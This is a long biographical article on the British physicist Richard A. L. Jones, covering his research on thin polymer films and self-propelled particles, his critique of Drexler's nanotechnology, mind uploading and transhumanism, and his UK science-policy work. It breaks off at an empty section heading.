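# Richard A. L. Jones: From Polymer Physics to Innovation Policy and the Critique of Transhumanism

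## Who is Richard Jones, and what did he find out about polymers?

Richard Anthony Lewis Jones (born 1961) is a British experimental physicist who spent his research career studying polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics and proteins, and especially how they behave at surfaces and in very thin films. Outside physics, most people read him for his argument that several famous predictions about technology rest on a mistaken picture of how matter and living things work at small scales. These include Eric Drexler's proposal to build machines from rigid parts positioned with atomic precision, the idea of running a particular person's mind on a computer, and the singularity, a predicted point at which self-improving machine intelligence makes technological change extremely fast. He has also written a good deal about how Britain spends its research money.

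Jones took his first degree at Cambridge in 1983 and his PhD there in 1987. After about two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, he returned to Cambridge in 1989 as a lecturer at the Cavendish Laboratory, the university's physics department. He moved to Sheffield in 1998, where he was professor of physics, and to Manchester in April 2020. He retired at the end of September 2025 and is now emeritus professor of materials physics and innovation policy. He combined laboratory work with university management and government advice, and he calls himself "a deviant physicist" in *On leaving the University of Manchester* (2025), a post on his blog, Soft Machines.

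### Long chains and ordinary heat

A polymer is a long chain molecule made of many repeated units. Jones's best-known experiments used polystyrene, the plastic in disposable cups. A single polystyrene chain can have thousands of units, and its backbone is a line of carbon atoms with a ring of six more carbon atoms attached to every second one. In the molten plastic, each chain coils randomly into a loose tangle, typically tens of nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre).

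Polymers belong to soft matter, along with gels and with colloids, which are fine particles suspended in a liquid. The energy of ordinary heat can easily change the structure of these materials. The bonds that hold a steel bar in shape are far too strong for room-temperature heat to break, but the weak attractions that determine how polymer chains arrange themselves have energies comparable to that of the heat. Heat also causes Brownian motion, the constant random movement of small objects struck by the molecules around them. This motion makes it hard to put a small object in a particular place, but it also makes self-assembly possible, in which molecules form ordered structures without anyone placing them one by one. Soap molecules in water, for instance, move through many arrangements and end up in clusters with their oily tails inside, because those clusters are the most stable arrangement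 they come across.

### Blends and their surfaces

Jones's doctoral thesis, *Mutual diffusion in miscible polymer blends*, was about how two polymers that can mix spread into each other. Most pairs of polymers can't mix. Small molecules mix readily because they have vastly more mixed arrangements than separated ones, but the units of a polymer chain are tied together, so mixing adds far fewer arrangements. Tiny differences in how strongly the units attract one another therefore determine whether two polymers mix, and also affect how fast differences in concentration even out.

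Jones next studied how equally tiny differences can decide which polymer ends up at the surface. Academic Tree's *Richard A.L. Jones* lists "Surface enrichment in an isotopic polymer blend", which he published in 1989 with Edward Kramer and others. The blend consists of ordinary polystyrene and polystyrene in which deuterium (heavy hydrogen) replaces the hydrogen, so the two kinds of chain differ only in the weight of some of their atoms. To see where each kind sits, the experimenter fires a beam of ions at the film at a shallow angle and knocks hydrogen and deuterium atoms out of it. Deuterium recoils with more energy than hydrogen, and atoms from deeper down lose energy on the way out, so the energies of the ejected atoms give the film's composition at each depth. The chains with deuterium had gathered at the surface.

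In 1991 Jones, Kramer and three colleagues published "Surface-directed spinodal decomposition" in *Physical Review Letters*. Spinodal decomposition occurs when a mixture cools suddenly to a temperature at which it is unstable. Every slight excess of one component grows, and the mixture separates throughout its volume into an interwoven pattern with a characteristic spacing but no preferred direction. The group found that near a surface that attracts one component, the mixture instead forms layers parallel to the surface, alternately rich in one polymer and the other. These layers extend some way into the film because the instability carries the surface's effect inwards from the chains touching it.

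Ion beams blur details smaller than a few tens of nanometres. To study finer ones, Jones turned to neutron reflectivity, in which neutrons bounce off a film at a glancing angle. Hydrogen and deuterium scatter neutrons very differently, so the strength of the reflection at each angle depends on how sharply one polymer gives way to the other. The measured width of the boundary between two polymers combines two effects. The chains intermingle over a short distance, and heat makes the boundary ripple with small capillary waves. The mean square height of the ripples is roughly (kT/2πγ) ln(L/l), where kT is the thermal energy, γ the interfacial tension (the energy cost of each unit of boundary area), and L and l the longest and shortest wavelengths that can form. For two incompatible plastics with a tension of about a thousandth of a newton per metre, the ripples are a couple of nanometres high.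 This is about as much as the intermingling, so attributing the whole measured width to intermingling would overestimate it. The Royal Society's *Professor Richard Jones FRS* describes his experiments on this broadening as "elegant" and credits him with pioneering the earlier ion-beam methods.

### The glass transition in thin films

Jones's work that drew the most attention came in 1994. As molten polystyrene cools, the segments of its chains move past one another more and more slowly. At the glass transition temperature, or Tg, which is around 370 kelvin (97 °C), they can no longer rearrange in the time available, and the liquid sets into a glass instead of crystallising. The glass is hard but keeps the liquid's disordered structure. Physicists often define Tg as the temperature at which the segments take about 100 seconds to rearrange.

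For a large lump of plastic, Tg is a property of the material, like its density. Joseph Keddie, Jones and Cory asked whether it stays the same in a film a few tens of nanometres thick on silicon. They used ellipsometry, which measures a film's thickness from the change in polarisation of light reflected off it. In *The properties of free polymer surfaces* (2004), Sharp, Teichroeb and Forrest describe such a measurement. They heated each film to 403 kelvin, cooled it to 313 at one degree a minute, and took a reading every half degree. As it cools, a film shrinks steadily while it is a melt, and about a third as fast once it is a glass. Plotted against temperature, its thickness therefore follows two straight lines, and Tg is the temperature at which they cross.

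Keddie, Jones and Cory reported in *Size-Dependent Depression of the Glass Transition Temperature in Polymer Films* (1994) that Tg falls as the film gets thinner. The drop becomes noticeable below about 40 nanometres. They fitted their data with a simple formula:

Tg(h) = Tg(bulk) × [1 − (A/h)^δ]

Here h is the thickness of the film and Tg(bulk) is the Tg of a thick sample, in kelvin. The fitted constants, which *The Thermodynamic Behaviors and Glass Transition on the Surface/Thin Film* (2015) repeats, are A = 3.2 nanometres and δ = 1.8. For a film 20 nanometres thick, A/h is 0.16, and 0.16 raised to the power 1.8 is about 0.037. Tg therefore drops by 3.7 per cent, from 373 kelvin to about 359, or 14 degrees. The drop shrinks quickly in thicker films, to 4 degrees at 40 nanometres and less than one degree at 100.

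The formula was fitted to data, not derived from theory, and it is inaccurate for the thinnest films. It predicts a drop of about 70 degrees at 8 nanometres, but Keddie and Jones (1995) reported a measured drop of 35 degrees in *Glass Transition Behavior in Ultra‐Thin Polystyrene Films*. They described the agreement with their earlier results as qualitative. According to *Glass transitions and dynamics in thin polymer films*, they later revised the exponent to 1.28 ± 0.20. New capacitance measurements in that paper gave a value close to 1.

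One possible explanation for the fall in Tg was that thin films squeeze the polymer chains, since a film thinner than a coiled chain must distort it. If that were the cause, long chains, which form bigger coils, would show the effect in thicker films than short chains do. Keddie, Jones and Cory found little dependence on chain length, so they ruled out squeezing as the main cause. They proposed instead that a thin liquid-like layer covers the surface of the glass, where chain segments have air on one side and more freedom to move. This layer thickens as the temperature approaches the glass transition, they suggested. It hardly matters in a thick film, but it could make up a substantial part of a 20-nanometre one.

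An obvious test of that explanation is to change the amount of free surface. A film stretched across a hole has two free surfaces, and *Effect of Free Surfaces on the Glass Transition Temperature* reports a drop of 70 degrees for one 29 nanometres thick. The 1994 formula gives much smaller drops: 7 degrees for a supported film of that thickness, and about 25 if one treats the free-standing film as two supported films of half the thickness, back to back. Sharp and colleagues review later work that accounts for the mismatch. The back-to-back rule holds well for chains of molecular weight below about 350,000. For chains above about 500,000, Tg falls linearly as the film thins and depends on chain length, which suggests that squeezing does play a part. The 1994 argument against squeezing therefore holds for films on a support but not for every film. Even in long-chain films, though, the large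 drop seems to need the free surfaces. In the experiments of *Reduced Glass Transition Temperatures in Thin Polymer Films*, free-standing films with a lowered Tg returned to the bulk value once the experimenters laid the same films on silicon.

If a film's free surface lowers its Tg, covering that surface should remove the reduction, but for years experiments found that it did not. Several groups evaporated metal or silicon oxide onto thin polystyrene films and measured the same reduced Tg as before, which Sharp and colleagues call a major obstacle to understanding the subject. They suspected the evaporation, so they capped films by a method that avoided it and found the bulk Tg at every thickness down to 7 nanometres. When they dissolved the cap away, the reduction came back. This is some of the strongest evidence in the dispute, because they removed and restored the free surface in the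 same samples. They also placed gold spheres 10 and 20 nanometres across on polystyrene a few degrees below its Tg. The spheres sank 3 to 4 nanometres and stopped, as they would in a shallow liquid layer on a solid base.

The Tg of a thin film also depends on what lies beneath it. *Influence of grafting on the glass transition temperature of PS thin films* (2017) describes experiments in which the Tg of 22-nanometre films rose and fell with the energy of the interface beneath them, and others in which 14-nanometre films on a layer of a different polymer showed almost no reduction in Tg. A strongly attractive support can raise Tg above the bulk value. This partly explains why researchers working with different polymers and supports have reported Tg rising, falling and staying the same as films get thinner.

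Karimi, Yin and Forrest (2024), in *Two relaxation mechanisms for rejuvenation of stable polystyrene glass*, still call the 1994 work a breakthrough, and its formula has held up better than one might expect of a purely empirical one. Hsu and Kremer (2023), in *Glass transition temperature of thin polymer films*, simulated model chains and recovered the formula's shape with an exponent of 2.0, consistent with the original 1.8 ± 0.2, and with almost no dependence on chain length. The remaining argument is largely about what the measured Tg means. In a bulk sample at Tg, every region relaxes in about 100 seconds. Karimi and colleagues point out that in a thin film at its measured Tg, the region near the surface relaxes much faster and the deeper part slower by many orders of magnitude, so the thin-film Tg is a kind of average and a different quantity from the bulk one. They also cite an experiment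 on a close relative of polystyrene that found no mobile layer anywhere in the film. *Mixed equilibrium/nonequilibrium effects govern surface mobility in polymer glasses* (2024) takes up another concern, that the usual measurements necessarily pass through a state out of equilibrium, which may itself affect the result.

Yadav and Roth (2026), in *Perylene Dye as a Measure of Dynamic Free Volume*, illustrate the difficulty with two fluorescent dyes. Pyrene, whose glow tracks changes in volume much as ellipsometry does, gives a Tg about 30 degrees below bulk in a 15-nanometre film. Perylene has a similar structure, but its glow tracks how fast the surrounding polymer moves, and it gives a Tg that does not change with thickness. In a thick sample the two kinds of measurement agree. Yadav and Roth treat the free surface as the primary source of the reduction in polystyrene, based on earlier experiments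 that placed pyrene at chosen depths in the film, so Keddie, Jones and Cory seem to have been right about the cause. It is still not known why the volume and motion measurements disagree in thin films. One suggestion is that they weight the fast-moving surface and the slower interior differently.

### Particles that propel themselves

By 2005, Jones's group at Sheffield was also trying to make single-molecule motors and tiny pumps from synthetic materials, using some of the principles that living cells use. In *Richard Jones*, a short self-portrait for another blog, Jones (2005) placed this work at the "speculative end" of his research. An experiment on self-propulsion followed in 2007.

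Making a very small object swim through water is hard for two reasons. At that scale viscosity overwhelms inertia, so the object can't coast, and a stroke that simply reverses itself returns it to where it began. Brownian motion also knocks it about and turns it round. *Self-motile colloidal particles* (Howse, Jones and colleagues, 2007) describes a swimmer with no moving parts, based on a scheme that co-author Ramin Golestanian had earlier proposed with two other theorists. The team coated one half of polystyrene spheres 1.62 micrometres across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre) with 5.5 nanometres of platinum and put them in water containing hydrogen peroxide. Platinum speeds the breakdown of the peroxide into water and oxygen, which produces more molecules than it uses up. These products build up on the coated side, and the difference in concentration across the sphere propels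 it.

The group filmed about 20 particles at each peroxide concentration, at 38 frames a second. Spheres without platinum only jittered, and so did platinum-coated spheres without peroxide. With peroxide, the coated spheres travelled up to a few micrometres, or about two body lengths, a second. Their speed rose with the peroxide concentration and then levelled off, much as an enzyme's reaction rate does when raw material is plentiful.

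The particles travelled straight only briefly. Howse and colleagues derived a formula for the average squared distance a particle covers in time t. Over short times it reduces to 4Dt + V²t², where D is the ordinary Brownian diffusion coefficient and V is the speed of propulsion. The second term describes motion in a straight line. But collisions with water molecules also rotate the sphere, and its direction of travel rotates with it because the push always comes from the platinum side. After a characteristic time τ, the particle has lost its original direction. Over much longer times the average squared distance becomes (4D + V²τ)t, which is proportional to time, as in any random walk, but the steps are much longer.

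For one particle in 10 per cent peroxide, the fit gave V = 3.1 micrometres a second, τ = 3.9 seconds and D = 0.31 square micrometres a second. The particle therefore travelled about 12 micrometres before Brownian motion randomised its direction. Its effective diffusion coefficient, D + V²τ/4, was about 9.7 square micrometres a second, some thirty times the value for Brownian motion alone. The average over all particles at the highest concentration was 9.0, a similar gain. The propulsion worked, but it did not control where the particle went. Bacteria such as *E. coli* are also turned by Brownian motion, and they drift towards food by alternating runs with random tumbles and adjusting the pattern. Howse and colleagues thought a synthetic particle might do something similar if its speed and turning could be controlled separately, but they had not built one.

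### Books and honours

Jones wrote two technical books, the monograph *Polymers at Surfaces and Interfaces* (1999, with Randal Richards) and the textbook *Soft Condensed Matter* (2002), and a book on nanotechnology for general readers, *Soft Machines*. He had written more than 190 research papers when he moved to the University of Manchester, according to the university's *New Chair in Materials Physics and Innovation Policy*.

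The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2006. It cites his experiments on surface segregation and capillary waves, and credits his thin-film measurements with starting a new field of research. It also describes his later work on proteins, which can lose their folded shape when they meet a surface. He and his colleagues showed that this depends strongly on how readily the surface takes up water, which matters for problems from equipment fouling to disease. The Institute of Physics gave him its Tabor Medal for contributions to nanoscience. Jones's *About Richard Jones* and the University of Manchester's *Professor Richard Jones to retire* (2025) both date the medal to 2009. Some accounts give 2008, but that year's medal went to the semiconductor physicist David Ritchie.

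## How did a polymer physicist come to write about nanotechnology and transhumanism?

Jones was arguing about nanotechnology well before his group published its swimming spheres. In a comment reprinted in Amor Mundi's *Richard Jones Is Talking Sense* (2009), he says he began working out his objections to Drexler in the late 1990s, in a couple of publications that few people noticed. This work grew into *Soft Machines: Nanotechnology and Life*, which Danaylov (2016), in *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism*, dates to 2004, though some listings give 2003. The book is about a choice his laboratory also faced, whether to make machines a few nanometres across by shrinking the engineer's gears and bearings or by borrowing from cells, whose machines are floppy molecules that change shape. The Sheffield group took the second approach with its synthetic motors and pumps.

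Jones started his blog in August 2004, partly to publicise the book, according to Physics World's *Blog life*. The following March he explained that he wanted to offer the view of "a jobbing scientist" and to examine received opinions about nanotechnology, whether they came from business, environmentalists, other nanoscientists or Drexler's followers. An early post on Soft Machines mentions Drexler's displeasure at the illustrations in Jones's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), which included a picture of a nanorobot with a caption calling it highly implausible. In the same article, Jones allowed that "radical nanotechnology" could still bring great benefits, and asked how best to get there.

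In 2005 Jones went to San Francisco to make his case at a weekend meeting of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote his ideas. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, written two decades later, he remembers a cordial reception and his discomfort among people whose beliefs he didn't share. The participants included dot-com millionaires, senior figures from the defence industry and the occasional congressman. He was puzzled that people who expected Drexler's machines also tended to expect radical life extension, superhuman artificial intelligence and a singularity, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, predicts for 2045. Jones called this set of beliefs a "belief package". It is close to transhumanism, the hope of overcoming human biological limits, including death, through technology.

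From 2007 to 2009 he was also senior strategic adviser for nanotechnology at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of Britain's physics and engineering research. He was on secondment from Sheffield to run a nanotechnology programme shared by several research councils. In the comments under his 2008 post *Coming soon (or not)*, he mentions that the councils were finalising a $60 million investment in nanomedicine, so he was criticising one kind of medical nanotechnology while helping to fund another. The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov had accused him of an ulterior motive, but withdrew the charge and apologised in the same thread.

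### Drexler's proposal

Drexler began with biology. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022), a sympathetic account, traces his idea to a 1981 paper in which he noted that proteins already serve as motors, cables, pumps and production lines. An engineer who could design proteins could therefore build molecular machinery. These machines would work only in liquid water, so Drexler proposed using them to build a second generation from inorganic materials that could run dry, perhaps even in a vacuum. *Engines of Creation* (1986) described what this might make possible, and *Nanosystems* (1992) worked out the engineering, including a motor that would turn 48 billion times a minute.

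This programme is molecular nanotechnology. If a machine can put every atom where its designer wants it, making an object becomes a matter of having the right instructions. But a single machine would be too slow, because objects contain so many atoms. Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, gives the example of a replacement pancreas, which has at least 80 billion cells of about 10¹⁴ atoms each. An arm that placed a million atoms a second would need some 250 billion years to build one. Drexler first proposed an assembler that copies itself, so that the number of arms keeps doubling. He later proposed a nanofactory, in which a vast number of tiny production lines work in parallel.

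The designs also account for heat. Thermal energy makes a part held by a support of stiffness s jitter by about √(kT/s). At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the jitter is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. With a softer support, the part would move too much to place an atom reliably. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains that this is why the designs rely on diamond, the stiffest material available.

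### Why water is a bad place for gears

Jones's objection is mostly about what surrounds the machine. One part of it is easy to put a number on. The Reynolds number compares the effect of an object's inertia with that of the fluid's viscosity:

Re = ρvL/η

Here ρ is the density of the fluid, η its viscosity, v the object's speed and L its size. For a device 100 nanometres across moving through water at one micrometre a second, Re = (10³ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁷)/10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. For a human swimmer it is around a million. Like the self-propelled spheres, such a device can't coast. If its motor cut out, drag would stop it within about a billionth of a second, before it had travelled the width of a proton. A flywheel exposed to the water would also be useless.

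Brownian motion, which is just as hard to escape, would carry the same device about 3 micrometres in any given direction in one second, three times as far as the motor would. The 2007 spheres kept their heading for a few seconds, but this time shrinks with the cube of the diameter, so a 100-nanometre device would lose its heading in about a thousandth of a second, after travelling roughly a nanometre. Surfaces also cause trouble, because the van der Waals force, a weak attraction between any two pieces of matter that come close together, makes small things stick, and proteins stick to almost everything.

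Cells depend on these conditions. Brownian motion delivers molecules to where the cell needs them, drives self-assembly, and jolts proteins into changing shape when their surroundings change. Molecules recognise one another by sticking selectively. A rigid machine has to resist all of this with stiffness, coatings and seals. Jones concludes that shrinking mechanical engineering to atomic size will be much harder than Drexler's followers think, and that biology, their favourite evidence that nanomachines can work, supports a different kind of machine.

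That argument is strong against machines inside the body but weaker against machines in a factory, because the Reynolds number describes the flow around a device and has no bearing on gears in a sealed, empty housing. Jones overstated his case in 2008 when he wrote that if rigid nanomachines worked only in cold and vacuum, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". Anissimov objected that a fully automated factory could pay for its own vacuum and coolant, and chipmakers already do much of their work in vacuum. Jones answered that ultra-high vacuum and liquid helium are very expensive, and that cheaper liquid nitrogen would only halve the jitter. Both points are right, but they concern cost. The absence of gears in cells also doesn't prove that gears must fail. Works in Progress notes that birds showed heavy objects could fly, and that aeroplanes then flew in a different way.

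### The exchange with Freitas and Merkle

The magazine IEEE Spectrum published Jones's article in June 2008, in a special report on the singularity. Its editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, openly scorned hopes for immortality, and the contents page said that tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics", a claim Jones had not made. His article says only that nobody knows whether complex rigid machines can survive in the conditions such robots would face. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed out the discrepancy and quoted *Soft Machines*, where he says he does not think the approach contradicts any physical law. Foresight's response was otherwise mild. It saw great near-term promise in soft machines, described work on diamond machinery as still at an early stage of computer simulation, and left open which approach would win.

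Robert Freitas, who designs medical nanorobots, and Ralph Merkle, a colleague whom Jones had met in 2005, objected more sharply. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) called the difficulties Jones had raised "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers" and listed nine points. Jones replied to each in February 2009, in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, and both men answered in the comments.

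Freitas and Merkle agreed with Jones that conditions in the body are viscous and dominated by adhesion. They disliked his comparison of a nanorobot to a rubber clock in a clothes dryer, and he admitted it was strained. He also accepted, up to a point, that manufacturers can make a machine in one environment for use in another, as chipmakers do. But a finished chip is sealed and exchanges only electrical signals with the outside, whereas a medical nanorobot must take in and give out molecules. It therefore needs a port that admits the right molecules and keeps everything else away from its gears. Freitas and Merkle had said that sealed housings would protect the gears, but Jones knew of no convincing design for the port, and they agreed that this problem was unsolved.

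The behavior of proteins at surfaces was part of Jones's own field. Freitas and Merkle wrote that engineers can control how proteins stick to small particles, and that diamond is biocompatible. The usual way to keep proteins off a surface is a polymer brush, a layer of chains attached to it by one end. Jones replied that brushes work well in the laboratory but less well in the body, which soon clears away drug capsules that have them. Diamond-like coatings on implants are safe in blood because albumin, a harmless protein, sticks to them more readily than a protein that promotes clotting. Freitas and Merkle answered that they knew nanorobots would need coatings. So Jones was right that bare diamond attracts proteins, and there was still no coating that lasts in the body.

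Freitas and Merkle remarked that diamond motors, unlike biological ones, don't need thermal noise, but this didn't answer Jones's objection that noise would harm them. Two other points needed calculations that nobody had done. Jones had warned in *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture*, quoted in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, that the outer atoms of very small diamond crystals rearrange themselves. Freitas and Merkle replied that most such crystals are stable if other atoms cap the surface properly, but Jones cited simulations in which capped particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged anyway. They also cited superlubricity, the near-disappearance of friction between rigid surfaces whose atoms don't line up. Jones doubted that parts a few nanometres across would be rigid enough, even if made of diamond, and asked for simulations of a real design. Freitas and Merkle agreed that both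 questions were open.

Freitas and Merkle had the stronger argument about how much effort had gone into diamond machinery. They denied that anyone had done 15 years of "intense research" on it. By their estimate, the company Zyvex had spent about $900,000 on it between 1999 and 2005 and their own institute no more than $100,000, while the US government's nanotechnology programme was spending about a billion dollars a year. Jones pointed to the large literature on moving single atoms, but that work doesn't test diamond gears. He also wrote that none of his objections was a proof of impossibility.

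In 2005, Jones set Drexler's supporters six tasks, including simulations with realistic heat and friction, an atom-by-atom model of Drexler's motor, and a design for a selective valve or pump. In an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, he saw some progress on the simulations, though it seemed to stop around 2008, and none on the motor or the valve. Foresight's James Lewis agreed that the issues "remain largely unanswered". In his recent retrospect on Soft Machines, Jones puts progress since 2005 at close to zero, but credits the biological approach with a Covid vaccine. He calls Drexler "interestingly wrong" and thinks American scientists treated him unfairly. *Nanotechnology* (1995), a notebook entry by someone whom *Engines of Creation* once convinced, similarly concludes in its July 2026 revision that molecular technology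 has turned out wet and chemical, and that this is not because scientists were too closed-minded to follow Drexler. Events have gone as Jones expected, though the diamond route has had so little funding that it has hardly been tested.

### Could a computer run someone's mind?

Jones's two subjects, nanotechnology and transhumanism, overlap in mind uploading, because some of its advocates want nanobots to read a living brain from the inside. He discussed uploading in the Soft Machines post *Your mind will not be uploaded*, written soon after the 2014 film *Transcendence*. He defines it as running a simulation of a particular person's brain whose outputs are indistinguishable from the brain's own.

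Jones starts with the problem of scanning a brain. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between them, and its thinnest fibres are only hundreds of nanometres across. Electron microscopes can trace these fibres, but only in thin slices of dead tissue. Magnetic resonance imaging leaves the brain whole but shows only details close to a millimetre in size. When Jones wrote, researchers had mapped the complete nervous system of one animal, a worm with 300 neurons. A map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024 and was also made from slices. Mapping a brain in fine detail therefore destroys it. Someone who is content for a copy to survive them might accept that, but the map would also leave out the brain's electrical activity, its ion gradients and what its molecules were doing at the moment of death.

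Jones argues that standard equations could not fill the gap, because a brain has no clean digital layer like a processor's. Engineers can simulate a phone's processor without knowing where its atoms are because they designed its transistors to switch cleanly, so that the logic doesn't depend on small physical differences between chips. Nobody designed the brain to work this way. Its synapses differ from one another, and learning keeps changing their physical structure.

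His next premise is that the molecule is the basic unit of information processing in living things. He draws on a 1995 paper by Dennis Bray, who pointed out that a protein can act as a logic gate by speeding up a reaction only when certain other molecules are bound to it. The reaction's products can then switch other proteins on or off. An amoeba, which has no neurons, responds to its surroundings in this way. Neurons added fast electrical signals to the same machinery, but both the signals and the changes that store memories still depend on proteins changing shape.

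Jones infers that a true simulation of a brain would have to be molecular, and that no foreseeable computer could run one. He gives no figure, but a rough estimate is possible. A hundred billion neurons of 10¹⁴ atoms each make 10²⁵ atoms. Simulations of moving atoms usually advance by about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds at a time, so one second of brain activity would take 10⁴⁰ atom updates. A computer that did 10¹⁸ of these a second would need about 300 trillion years.

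It is doubtful that a simulation must be molecular just because brains compute with molecules. A phone computes with electrons, but simulations of phones don't model them. Designers made that possible, but evolution can also produce parts whose behaviour hardly depends on molecular detail. A neuron either fires or doesn't, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which Jones mentions, describe the impulse well from the average behaviour of large numbers of channels. Brownian motion is a reason to expect other parts of the brain to work this way, because the constant buffeting would wreck thinking if it depended on the exact position of every molecule. A simulation might need to track only the numbers and states of certain molecules at each synapse, which is far less than tracking 10²⁵ atoms, and Jones himself speaks of the "relevant molecules".

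His premises do establish that a wiring diagram isn't enough to upload a mind. Nobody knows which molecular details matter, and someone would have to determine them for a hundred trillion synapses in one particular brain. This is good support for his firm conclusion that nobody alive now will be uploaded. But some people alive today will live into the next century, and a technological forecast that long can't be as secure as the biology behind it.

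Jones also suggests, "only very tentatively", that uploading may be impossible in principle, though he does not think the brain is a quantum computer. He traces the random jostling of molecules to quantum fluctuations, which give rise to the van der Waals force. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has speculated that some quantum uncertainty is left over from the beginning of the universe and that ordinary probabilities can't describe it. If that is true, and if van der Waals forces carry this uncertainty into the brain, no simulation could capture a person's decisions. Without Aaronson's speculation the argument fails, because artificial random numbers with the right statistics would work as well as real noise. Even a perfect physical duplicate of a brain would soon make different choices from the original, so a simulation doesn't need to match every choice either.

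Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist and former manager in European science centres, has a simpler answer. In *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones* (2016), he writes that if minds need a material with particular physical properties, engineers will have to make one. That would keep uploading possible in principle, but it would give up the idea that originally made uploading attractive, that a mind is software which any sufficiently powerful computer could run.

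### *Against Transhumanism*

The book Prisco reviewed in January 2016, *Against Transhumanism*, is a free 54-page e-book that collects Jones's essays on nanotechnology, uploading and the movement behind them. One chapter traces the movement's history. *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism* (Prisco, 2015) reprints passages in which Jones finds two lines of descent. One runs through the British scientific left between the wars. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism", and in 1929 the Marxist scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people improving themselves until consciousness turned into light. The other begins with the nineteenth-century Russian mystic Nikolai Fyodorov, who wanted science to gather the scattered atoms of the dead and rebuild their bodies. It continues through his follower Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the rocket pioneer.

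Prisco thinks this history is correct, and he doesn't mind it because he is a transhumanist who considers the movement essentially religious. An idea's origins can explain why it appeals to people, but they can't show that it is false. A commenter on Jones's blog made a similar point in 2008. Jones replied that people have promised eternal life for so long that anyone who knows the history must ask what is different this time.

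The e-book's political chapter follows Dale Carrico, the rhetoric scholar who writes Amor Mundi. Jones says one could argue that transhumanism is "the state religion of Californian techno-neoliberalism", which justifies the power of people who already have it (quoted in Amor Mundi's *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms*, 2015). Prisco sees some truth in this but replies that others are trying to use technology to give power back to ordinary people.

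Jones's more practical worry is about research funding. In "The Economy of Promises", a 2008 essay that he reprinted on Soft Machines, he describes how press offices turn a cautious "could" into a near-certainty, and how grant applications reward scientists for overpromising. He found an extreme case in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which cites a German experiment as evidence that electronics can communicate with neurons without touching them. Jones looked up the paper and found that the experimenters had grown the neurons directly on the transistors. He fears that talk of uploading could lead funders to favour computer models of the brain over experiments on diseases such as Alzheimer's.

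Jones doesn't estimate how much money has moved for such reasons. His clearest example of overselling comes from a mainstream agency, the US National Cancer Institute, whose plan began with the goal of "eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015". Prisco objects to the word "distort". He writes that citizens who try to influence research priorities are practising democracy, and that speculative research is cheap. That is a fair defence of open lobbying, but it doesn't excuse claims that the cited experiments fail to support.

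Much of the disagreement between Jones and Prisco is about timing, and they are closer on the main question than the e-book's title suggests. Prisco agrees that uploading is very unlikely to arrive in time for anyone now alive, and expects it, along with molecular nanotechnology, in the time of "our grandchildren, or theirs". Jones had written in 2008 that halting ageing at some unspecified date was an interesting idea, and that the crucial test was the promise to do it within the audience's lifetime.

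Prisco also dismisses as a straw man the charge of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed course whatever people decide. He says that transhumanists like him make plans rather than predictions. This defends Prisco well but not Kurzweil, who predicted a date for the singularity and was Jones's main target. When a reader of Prisco's review suggested that Jones was a transhumanist who hadn't realised it yet, Jones replied that he was "much too much of a miserable git".

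## How did he come to advise on science policy, and what did he argue for?

Jones came to science policy through university management. In 2009, as his secondment to the nanotechnology programme ended, he became Sheffield's Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research and Innovation, a post he held until 2016. He was responsible for the university's research and for helping companies and public services use it. He helped develop a manufacturing district around the university's Advanced Manufacturing Research Centre, on the border between Sheffield and Rotherham, where engineers work with companies on production methods. On her blog, Occam's Typewriter, the Cambridge physicist Athene Donald recommended the posts he was writing about what had gone wrong with British innovation.

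Barnsley, a former coal-mining town north of Sheffield, had seen less of this. In autumn 2015, at the signing of a deal to give the Sheffield region more control over its own affairs, the leader of Barnsley Council, Sir Steve Houghton, asked Jones what "you lot" had ever done for the town. Jones thought it a good question and later returned with an answer, which he repeats in *What has science policy ever done for Barnsley?*, a 2016 post on Soft Machines. The manufacturing centre attracted investment and made local firms more productive. Its training centre had more than 400 apprentices, most sponsored by local firms, and the university worked with Barnsley's college and hospital. He did not estimate how much all this had added to incomes in the town, and concluded that science policy had not done nearly enough for places like it.

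The same post compares regional spending on research and development (R&D). East Anglia, which includes Cambridge, spent €1,388 a head and South Yorkshire €244. Most of the difference was in business R&D, which was €914 a head in East Anglia and €80 in South Yorkshire. Inner London had plenty of public research but only €323 a head in business R&D, and Jones wondered whether a visitor from Barnsley might see its grand new laboratories as "science as an ornament to a prosperous society". He didn't think Barnsley could become another Cambridge. He wanted better technical training, research centres that help firms adopt new technology, and a government that buys innovative products.

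By then he was also advising national bodies. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Richard Jones* lists most of these posts. He took up the last one in the table after moving to Manchester.

| Post | Dates | What the body did |
|---|---|---|
| Member, Council of EPSRC, the physics and engineering funder | 2013–2018 | Oversaw how EPSRC divided its money between research programmes |
| Member, Industrial Strategy Commission | 2017 | Ran an independent inquiry, based at Sheffield and Manchester universities, into what a long-term industrial strategy should contain |
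| Chair, technical advisory group for the Knowledge Exchange Framework | After the government commissioned the framework in 2017 | Advised on how to compare English universities' work with businesses and the public |
| Independent science adviser, Innovation Greater Manchester | From April 2021 | Brought councils, businesses and universities together to plan innovation across the city-region |

Policy@Manchester (2017) notes that the Industrial Strategy Commission treated regional inequality as a major economic problem, which was also becoming Jones's main theme.

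### Did weak research cause Britain's slowdown?

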